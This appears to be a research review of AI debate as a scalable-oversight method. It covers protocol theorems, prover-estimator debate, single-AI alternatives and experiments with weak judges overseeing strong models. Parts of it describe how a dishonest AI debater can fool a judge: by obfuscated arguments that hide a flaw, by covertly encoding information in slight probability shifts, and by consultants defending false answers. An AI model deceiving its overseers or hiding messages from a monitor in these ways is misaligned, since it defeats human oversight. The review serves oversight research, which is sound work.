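| Variable, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

With fixed answers, the honest debater always wins. With variable answers, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. This margin is thin, but taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would reduce the error rate to about 2%.

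Similar bounds hold when nobody has supplied the instructions. Alice then proposes a solution with an argument for it, and the computation consists of checking that argument. The theorem doesn't count the time she takes to find the solution.

### When human answers vary

The 2018 protocol had trouble with questions whose answers can vary. If a process involves chance, Alice can choose an unlikely outcome at every step. Each outcome looks plausible by itself, so Bob can't point to a single false step, but the final result may be one that would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

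The 2023 protocol takes the choice away from Alice. At each step she states only a probability, for example that three-quarters of raters would say a study has a clear methodological flaw. A copy of each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. The result is a fair random number as long as at least one copy is honest. If this number is no greater than Alice's probability, the transcript records "yes" for that step, and otherwise "no".

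Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks Alice has stated a wrong probability. The judge then puts that one question to human raters many times and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close and loses otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI might have to find the relevant studies, exclude the badly designed ones and analyse the rest. If Bob disputes the exclusion of one study, the raters consider only that study.

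Many small errors could still add up. A task that succeeds only if 1,000 judgements all come out "yes", each with a probability of 99.9%, succeeds 37% of the time. If Alice lowers each probability to 99.8%, which hardly anyone would notice, it succeeds 14% of the time. The theorem accounts for this with K, the most that the final probability can move for each unit of change in the individual probabilities. In this example K is above 200. The protocol saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, and it is most useful if K doesn't grow at all.

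Even a constant number of human answers can be very large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to the disputed question to detect an error of a fraction of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and it uses different constants. A proof designed to keep the number of answers low might need far fewer. The published theorem describes how the required work grows with the length of the task, but it would be no use for estimating how much work an experiment would take.

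*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the margin of error in this protocol also lets Alice pass on information unrelated to the task. She can encode it by shifting her probabilities slightly up or down while staying close enough to the truth to win. The amount in each round is tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having Bob check for persistent bias across several rounds as well as for errors in single ones, which reduces how much Alice can pass on but doesn't eliminate it. The original theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the verdict is right.

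The scheme is practical to train because only the judge's questions go to human raters. The debaters instead predict what people would say, using what they learned from text and earlier debates. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debates without people and would trust Alice's output unless Bob objected.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They found that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint added for each input length.

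Their method makes the judge's own work a subject of the debate. Alice writes out every step of the procedure that an ordinary judge would apply after reading the whole exchange, and Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong. If the procedure is a circuit of m logic gates, naming a gate takes log₂ m bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, for the gate's output and its two inputs.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places the judge might look at next, so a judge who reads 10 bits can reach only about 1,000 places. If any one of a million input bits could change the answer, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge pick places at random saves at most three bits.

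The method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs at least around 20 queries for a million-bit input, although they present that figure as enough however hard the problem is. If the judge's procedure had a trillion gates, the method would use 43. Both numbers are tiny, so the judge's reading time is no longer a strong theoretical objection to debate. But the debaters in these proofs again have unlimited computing power, and the proofs don't include a human oracle. It is an open question whether the result holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

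### Doing without the opponent

Protocols other than debate can also provide guarantees like these. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AIs, properly motivated to argue, one of which tells the truth. They therefore looked for protocols with a single AI. These resemble consultancy, except that the judge's questions follow a mathematical procedure likely to expose a false claim.

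Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on many unpredictable answers all being right, and there is no opponent to point out a wrong one, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers change.

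Suppose that the contract review had been robust to changes in 1% of its 50,000 judgements. To alter the result, Alice would have to falsify more than 500 of them, and a random sample of 500 would include at least one of the false judgements more than 99% of the time. The actual protocols are more complicated, because later questions can depend on earlier answers, and Alice might invent convenient questions once she saw what the judge was checking. In some versions, she has to send short mathematical summaries of her questions and answers in advance, which limit her freedom to change them.

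If the computation is robust to changes in a share ε of the answers, the version that needs the fewest human judgements uses a number roughly proportional to 1/ε. That version protects only against cheaters limited to polynomial time. Protection against unlimited cheaters can require more judgements when questions depend on one another. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one query, but it requires the black box to have a special algebraic structure. A database can be given that structure, but nobody knows how to give it to human judgement.

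In the original contract review, a single false judgement changed the outcome. A random sample of 500 would have found it 1% of the time, and Bob found it every time. The case for an opponent is strongest here and weaker when human answers vary, because the debate theorem then also needs a computation that isn't too sensitive to slight changes in those answers. K limits the effect of such changes, however many answers they involve, while robustness concerns large changes to a few answers. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is desirable anyway, since people make mistakes and an important decision shouldn't depend on a single mistake. Developers could often add robustness by asking several people the same question.

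One of their objections overstates what doubly-efficient debate requires. The honest debater must be able to do the computation, but the dishonest one may be far more powerful. Their objection about motivation does apply. Debate has to assume an honest opponent, and a single-AI protocol removes that assumption for robust tasks. Debate may still be easier to carry out in ordinary language, where Bob only has to point to a bad sentence, whereas Chen and colleagues' protocols need the task in the form of an exact circuit. DeepMind's preference for debate is reasonable on this evidence, but it now rests on the fragile tasks and on convenience rather than on the lack of an alternative.

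In both lines of work, the human's answers count as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who checks a single AI's claims and sometimes makes mistakes. The person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks. More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the person handles each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim that has to pass 20 checks might be accepted only 36% of the time. Debate has an advantage because it can reduce the dispute to one check, although a mistake on that check decides the outcome.

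### What the theorems assume

No single theorem needs every assumption below. Together they cover the results on debate.

- The task can be written as a procedure. For doubly-efficient debate, the procedure must also leave a transcript of feasible length that a person could, with enough patience, have checked in full.
- The human's answer to each individual question is right by definition. Where answers vary, each is an independent draw from probabilities that stay the same throughout the debate.
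- The judge follows the rules and decides on the disputed step alone. The judge must also see the real evidence. As Irving and colleagues put it, nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin is never revealed.
- Both debaters can predict the human's answers, and do so very accurately.
- The honest debater can carry out the whole computation and find any false step. In the 2018 theorem, the NEXP result and the 2026 result on reading, this takes unlimited computing power.
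- For open-ended tasks, the debater with a true claim has already found a solution and an argument that supports it.
- One debater's gain is the other's loss, and they don't collude.
- Under cross-examination, copies of a debater can't communicate, and nobody can alter a transcript after writing it.
- Where answers vary, K is small, and the computation gives the right result more than two-thirds of the time.
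- Training finds the honest strategy. The theorems prove that the strategy exists and has the better expected score, which is a reason for training to favour it. They don't prove that training will reach it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the need for a transcript that people could check a limitation. A very capable AI might reach a correct answer in polynomial time by a route that has no such transcript. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power to deal with such cases makes obfuscated arguments possible again. The 2023 paper leaves open whether an intermediate model would let the honest debater win efficiently without a transcript that people could check.

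## Can a dishonest debater hide the flaw in an argument?

Most theorems about debate assume that the honest debater can find any false step. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported that when people debated each other, a dishonest debater could frequently build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

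### How the problem came up

The finding came from the OpenAI project that introduced cross-examination. Team members and contractors debated physics puzzles, with crowd workers as judges. To qualify, a worker had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't work out the answer alone.

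Whenever a dishonest tactic succeeded, the team changed the rules. For instance, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team made both sides break their answers into explicit subclaims. One subclaim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the final round won the debate. Rules like these dealt with evasiveness and ambiguity, but as far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument for every physics question it had studied.

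To defend a false answer, a debater can pick a related subclaim that has about an even chance of being true, then argue both that it is true and that it implies the answer. One of these two statements must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits each statement the same way. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic where exactly one of the final statements is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and an opponent who picks one at random finds the false one about 0.1% of the time.

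### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors. The honest debater runs such a test, gives a proof that the test is reliable, and concludes that RSA-2048 has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without information about the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them.

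The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it and another who disputes it but can't point to an error. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

The factoring example probably wouldn't defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than factors. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and an error in any of many steps could overturn them. For some arguments, the team had written out about 30 steps and covered less than half of the argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Debaters also couldn't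 just give their real reason for believing an answer, since it was often an intuition from solving many similar problems, which a layperson can't check.

The 2018 protocol and cross-examination both rely on Bob to choose the false step, so they fail if he can't find it. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a version of the argument that a human could judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters can then explore only part of it, so the debate again depends on Bob finding the false step.

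Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would let a judge trust arguments of exponential length. They concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in MA, a complexity class that is roughly NP with a checker who can also flip coins. They thought that in practice a judge could trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. The argument would have to be fairly short, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps were wrong.

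### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. As the estimator, he only has to state how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, breaks up the claim and also chooses which part to debate next, which her opponent used to decide.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
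2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for combining them. The claim might be true if all the subclaims are true, for example, or if most of them are.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The protocol compares these probabilities with Bob's earlier one for the whole claim. If they don't fit together, Alice gains or loses according to whether she named the right direction.
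5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. Alice again gains or loses according to whether she named the direction of Bob's error.

In the last round, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so a late success can outweigh earlier losses. Alice also receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's first probability favours her answer.

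The amounts depend on the size of Bob's error. Barnes and Christiano had already found that simply choosing the better answer rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time.

### One faulty function in a hundred

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one enormous function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

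Suppose instead that the program has 100 functions. Alice claims that the program works and, as subclaims, that each function is correct. From experience with similar programs, both debaters know that exactly one function is faulty, but not which one. The judge lacks this experience but can check any single function. If Bob had to name the faulty function, he would be right 1% of the time, and Alice would win the other 99%.

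As the estimator, he can give each function a 0.99 probability of being correct. If he treated them as independent, the probability that they all work would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. He can do better because he knows that exactly one is faulty. If the first function is correct, he gives the second a probability of 98/99, and so on. If the first 99 are correct, he gives the last one a probability of zero. Each function still has an overall probability of 0.99, but the probability that the whole program works is zero.

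Alice must now find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob's estimate is too low for 99 of the functions. If she picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.01 with 99% probability and loses 0.99 with 1% probability, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". Bob has prevented her from profiting even though he hasn't found the bug.

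This works only because Alice doesn't know where the bug is either. If she did, she could pick the faulty function, say "too high" and gain 0.99. When asked about this, Irving replied that Bob needs to know whatever Alice knows. He thinks this is possible if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

### The stability condition

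Now suppose that all 100 functions are correct and Alice honestly says so. Bob can lie by giving the same estimates. Alice can challenge his estimate for any function as too low and gain 0.01, but this is a small penalty for calling a true claim certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable.

Suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most some small amount, and he can correlate these errors however he likes. The argument is ρ-stable if his probability for the whole claim can then be off by at most ρ times that amount. For the program, ρ is 100, because errors of 0.01 were enough to move the claim from certainly true to certainly false.

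An argument that rests on a majority of the evidence can be much more stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If 50 do, one bad paper overturns the claim, but if 66 do, overturning it takes 17 bad papers. The table shows what an honest Alice would earn with one round of subclaims before the judge's decision, with stakes of 1/16 for her initial answer, 1/4 for the subclaims and 1 for the final decision.

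| Alice's true argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Alice earns if Bob agrees | Alice earns if Bob calls the claim certainly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 functions are correct | 1 of 100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Since Bob loses whatever Alice earns, he benefits from lying in the first two cases but not in the third. Making the stakes grow 100-fold each round would remove his incentive to lie about the program. But with those stakes, if Bob agreed with her, Alice would earn only 0.0001 for a true answer and an average of zero for a false one, and detecting that difference in training would take a huge number of debates.

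### What the theorem guarantees

Let n be the length of the question, q the number of subclaims in each round and d the number of rounds before the final decision. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two bounds:

- An honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, however powerful, provided that she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable.
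- For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average earnings below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small allowance η. The size of his strategy grows no faster than q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η², and it can call on Alice's own strategy at each step.

(The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in how it defined stability. These bounds come from the revision of July 2026.)

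The second bound doesn't require stability or assume that Alice knows the answers to her own subclaims, so it covers obfuscated arguments. Together, the bounds imply that Alice does best by answering correctly. If each of her two conditions fails on at most 1% of questions, and the allowance and any shortfall in training are small enough, she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly at equilibrium. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. To approximate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

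The proof constructs Bob's estimates step by step. He begins by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. If one of Alice's tests can distinguish his estimates from the truth on average, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, none of her tests works any more, so she can't reliably tell which way he is wrong. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but he would still have to be found through training.

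He may also need an enormous amount of computation, because he has to represent a probability for every combination of subclaims. This is why the bound contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion with ten subclaims and about 10⁹⁰ with 100. The simple rule in the software example needed little computation because the bug was equally likely to be anywhere, but the theorem has to cover every strategy Alice might use. For the guarantee to be useful, she would have to divide the program into a tree with few branches at each level, such as ten groups of ten functions.

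### Honest arguments that are fragile

If Alice has a true but unstable argument, she may be unable to win with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Instability might prevent the AI from proving something true, but it wouldn't help the AI benefit from a falsehood.

Beth Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she said the protocol doesn't solve her 2020 examples. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same. Irving agreed.

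Barnes read the 2025 definition of stability as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The revised definition allows these arguments, but if all q subclaims must be true, ρ equals q, so the reward for honesty shrinks as fast as the tree of subclaims grows. The protocol then has little advantage over checking parts of the tree at random, and her objection still holds.

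One way to make an argument more stable is to find several independent pieces of evidence for each judgement and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works if there is enough evidence, using an idea that John von Neumann developed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the evidence has to be independent. Ten clinical trials run by separate teams might qualify, but ten papers that analyse the same faulty dataset would not.

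The protocol can't check for independence, which weakens the claim that stability matters only for usefulness. If Alice presents the ten papers as independent, the majority can be wrong, and the debate may work as intended and still support the wrong result. Someone has to establish independence by other means, perhaps through a further debate about where the evidence came from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to do this in general.

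For some questions, it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, suggested testing whether debaters can convince a judge that a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, since showing that some other proof works wouldn't establish which proof the textbook uses.

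People's answers may also be wrong in a consistent direction. A commenter asked what would happen if people rated every gloomy claim as improbable, since Alice chooses the subclaims and could word them to exploit this. Irving acknowledged this was a big issue. If people are biased about the basic questions, even an exhaustive check of the argument can give the wrong result, though a different protocol might withstand some kinds of bias. He was particularly concerned about companies that plan to use such methods to supervise AI safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

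### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that honesty is Alice's best strategy on average over many questions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, showed that a protocol can handle the same stable problems and make honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that an average-case analysis was necessary.

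Alice breaks up the claim and states which subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses. Otherwise he draws a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from her argument. In the example of the 99 papers, suppose Alice says that 66 support the claim when it is actually false. At least 17 of the 66 must then be bad, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of drawing a bad one. If she says that only 50 support it, he wins by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

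With five rounds of arguments like the first one, the chance of following false subclaims all the way down is at least 1 in 4⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. After 5,000 debates, Bob would have caught Alice with more than 99% probability, although the whole tree would contain 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final subclaims. He doesn't need to estimate how likely each paper is to be sound, and his strategy doesn't depend on how Alice plays.

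Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box it can only query. To find a flaw reliably, the debaters need on the order of ρᵈ answers. For an argument in which every subclaim must be true, this is the size of the whole tree.

This result largely confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion. When human judgement is treated as a black box, debate can verify long arguments if they are robust, but changing the rules won't let it verify long, fragile ones efficiently. Chen and colleagues' protocols with a single AI also needed robust computations, and Li and colleagues show that their condition is closely related to stability.

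Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption. Barnes had suggested something similar. In the RSA-2048 example, debaters who understand mathematics can quickly tell whether a step in the proof about prime testing is right, but they can't use that understanding to tell which range contains a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference could accept some long, fragile arguments, but nobody has published one that detects it in general.

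Obfuscated arguments might also be rare in practice. Barnes thinks her recipe may not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she finds it fairly easy to think of cases where an AI knows something but has no short and stable argument for it. Her example, which she credits to Christiano, is an AI that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations.

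### A first attempt with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator, in what they describe as the first full test of the protocol. They used Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and questions from the QuALITY reading test. They updated the estimator in every training iteration and the prover in every fifth. Larger models judged the final subclaims.

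Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. Larger models showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the story.

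Guan and Hou argue that training doesn't reliably reach the theorem's equilibrium, and that small models aren't the only reason. Their evidence that there are other reasons is weak, because the 8-billion-parameter model received only 120 training iterations, which took four days. More importantly, a prover that can't write relevant subclaims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts instead of using the protocol's payoffs. They don't regard their results as a refutation of the protocol. Their experiments didn't test its defence against obfuscated arguments, since the debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws.

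DeepMind has had more success with debate training on mathematics problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes this work, in which two AIs argue to convince a judge. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments on scalable oversight since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped to see more debates with human participants and to build datasets that probe for the problem. Barnes wants such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. An experiment that tests only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

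## Can weak models judge strong ones?

An inexpensive way to test debate is to instruct existing models to argue and count how often a weaker judge picks the right answer. Researchers call such tests "inference-only" because neither the debaters nor the judge are trained for their roles. DeepMind's main published test of debate, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), is inference-only. It checked whether some promising earlier results would hold up on a wider range of tasks. The earlier experiments had made judges weaker mainly by not letting them read a story that the debaters could read.

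### Judges who couldn't read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as both debaters and judges. The judge saw hard questions from the QuALITY reading test, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters had read the story, which created an information asymmetry: the judge may be as clever as the debaters but knows less. Because the stories were science fiction, general knowledge was little help, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

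The debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge decided when to stop, and scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who finished 90% sure of the right answer scored about −0.15, and one who finished 90% sure of the wrong answer scored about −3.3. Judges therefore had reason to admit doubt and to stop once another round was unlikely to help.

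Most of the 19 participants had competitive debating experience, and 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The judges' mistakes suggested that they would do better in debate and worse in consultancy if the debaters and consultants were more skilled. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did no better in debate than in consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they might not have prompted it well enough.

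A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a gain with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid QuALITY stories from the judge. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a model picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit.

| Share of answers correct | Model as judge | Person as judge |
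|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 93% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Every model was more convincing when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was largest for the most persuasive models. Debate depends on this trend, since training would reward persuasiveness.

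However, all of this evidence came from one reading test. Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges in Khan's study did better with the verified quotations alone than with the quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds of debate didn't help them. The debaters may therefore have helped mainly by finding the relevant passages. That wouldn't help a judge who can already see everything but can't follow the reasoning.

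### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues kept the hidden text in three tasks and removed it from the other six. They turned every question into a choice between two answers.

| Group | Tasks | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ, on Wikipedia articles; GPQA-extractive, on very hard science questions with an expert's explanation | The article or explanation |
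| Closed | MMLU, on exam subjects; GSM8KQA, on school mathematics; PrOntoQA, on logical deduction; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; GPQA, the same science questions without the explanation | Only ability |
| Multimodal | MMMU, on college-level questions with images | Only ability |

In GSM8KQA, for example, the question might be how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. The two answers are short computer programs, and only one calculates the right number. The judge and the debaters are given the same information.

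The team sampled 128 questions from each task and made about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as debater and consultant in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, a small open model; GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were roughly equal; and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so on the multimodal task the judge was as strong as the debaters. These models are more than two years old, so the results describe what AI could do in early 2024.

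There were six protocols:

- **Direct answering without the article.** The judge answers alone.
- **Direct answering with the article.** The judge answers alone after reading the text that the other extractive protocols hide.
- **Consultancy.** The experimenters assign the consultant's answer and run each question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.
- **Debate.** Two copies of the model defend opposite answers over three rounds. In each round, they write at the same time, without seeing each other's new argument.
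- **Open consultancy.** The consultant argues for the answer it would give if someone simply asked it the question.
- **Open debate.** One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would give, and its opponent has to defend the other.

The team drew its results for the open protocols from the existing debates and consultancies, using only those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own.

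In one consultancy, the question was when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant had to argue for 1996. The judge asked which program had won and against whom. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but not the player. When pressed, it said that records from the time were hard to find and that the achievement mattered more than the details. The judge's questions had exposed the weakness of the case without an opponent's help, and the judge chose 2016, which the dataset counts as correct.

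### Is debate better than no help at all?

On the extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. The results were much less favourable to debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues published the accuracies as charts, and they describe the following comparisons in the text between debate and a judge who answers alone without the article.

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks | Multimodal task |
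|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the protocols were equally good. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges on the closed tasks, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. With two judges, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one comparison will fall below 0.05 by luck, so a single result of 0.037 is weak evidence that debate beats no help. The team itself described the benefit for these judges as small or absent.

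The number of questions also limits how small an effect the experiment could detect. If a judge is right about 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error is roughly four percentage points for the 640 closed questions, five for the 384 extractive ones and eight for the 128 multimodal ones. The team compared protocols on the same questions, which narrows these margins somewhat. The closed-task results are compatible with a modest benefit from debate, but they rule out a gain close to the 28 points that Khan's human and model judges both got on QuALITY.

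Even on the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself. Debate gave the judge some of the missing information, but less than the judge could have found by reading. This isn't surprising, and nobody would use debate to replace an article that the judge could read. But it means these tasks show only how well debate works as a partial substitute for reading.

### Why beating consultancy isn't enough

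Debate did better than consultancy on all the tasks, which researchers had previously shown only on QuALITY. The multimodal result is less certain than the others. The main text calls consultancy significantly worse on that task, but an appendix says the p-value for debate against consultancy was not low.

Consultancy is easy to beat because the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right on 50% of questions, even if the model can answer nearly all of them correctly. When Gemini Pro 1.5 could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones, so a judge would do well on the closed tasks by simply accepting the model's choice.

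Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't distinguish true answers from false ones. The forced lies make sense for that purpose. The comparison shows that an opponent helps a judge who faces a skilled liar, but not that debate gives better feedback than developers could get by other means. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this and called consultancy a weak baseline.

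They also stated what would have impressed them. Strong evidence for debate would be a significant improvement over direct answering without the article, and ideally accuracy as high as when the judge reads the article. They concluded that they had seen neither. (Debate did pass the easier of these tests on the extractive tasks, but there the judge's ignorance was artificial.)

### When the AI picks its own side

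The open protocols are closer to real training, where a model usually gives the answer it thinks best and is sometimes mistaken.

In open consultancy, the judges were poor at noticing mistakes, agreeing with the consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they agreed with the protagonist somewhat less often than in consultancy when it was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

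This pattern doesn't always lead to higher accuracy. On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate, because the consultant was right so often that they did better by trusting it. On the closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both protocols, and the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

But accuracy is a poor measure of what training needs. Suppose a model answers 100 closed questions and gets 84 right, and suppose the judge in open consultancy accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The judge gives the correct verdict about 77 times. Now suppose the judge in open debate accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. It gives the correct verdict only 75 times. Yet the consultancy judge rewards false answers exactly as often as true ones, so training on its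 verdicts would give the model no reason to prefer the truth. The debate judge rewards true answers much more often. (The acceptance rates are invented, but they follow the pattern that the team found.)

This seems to be the experiment's best evidence for debate, because it doesn't depend on forcing a consultant to lie and it concerns the failure that oversight is supposed to prevent. However, the opponent in open debate always had to disagree. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose freely, so that they could agree when the protagonist was right. That might avoid some of the loss on questions where the model was already correct.

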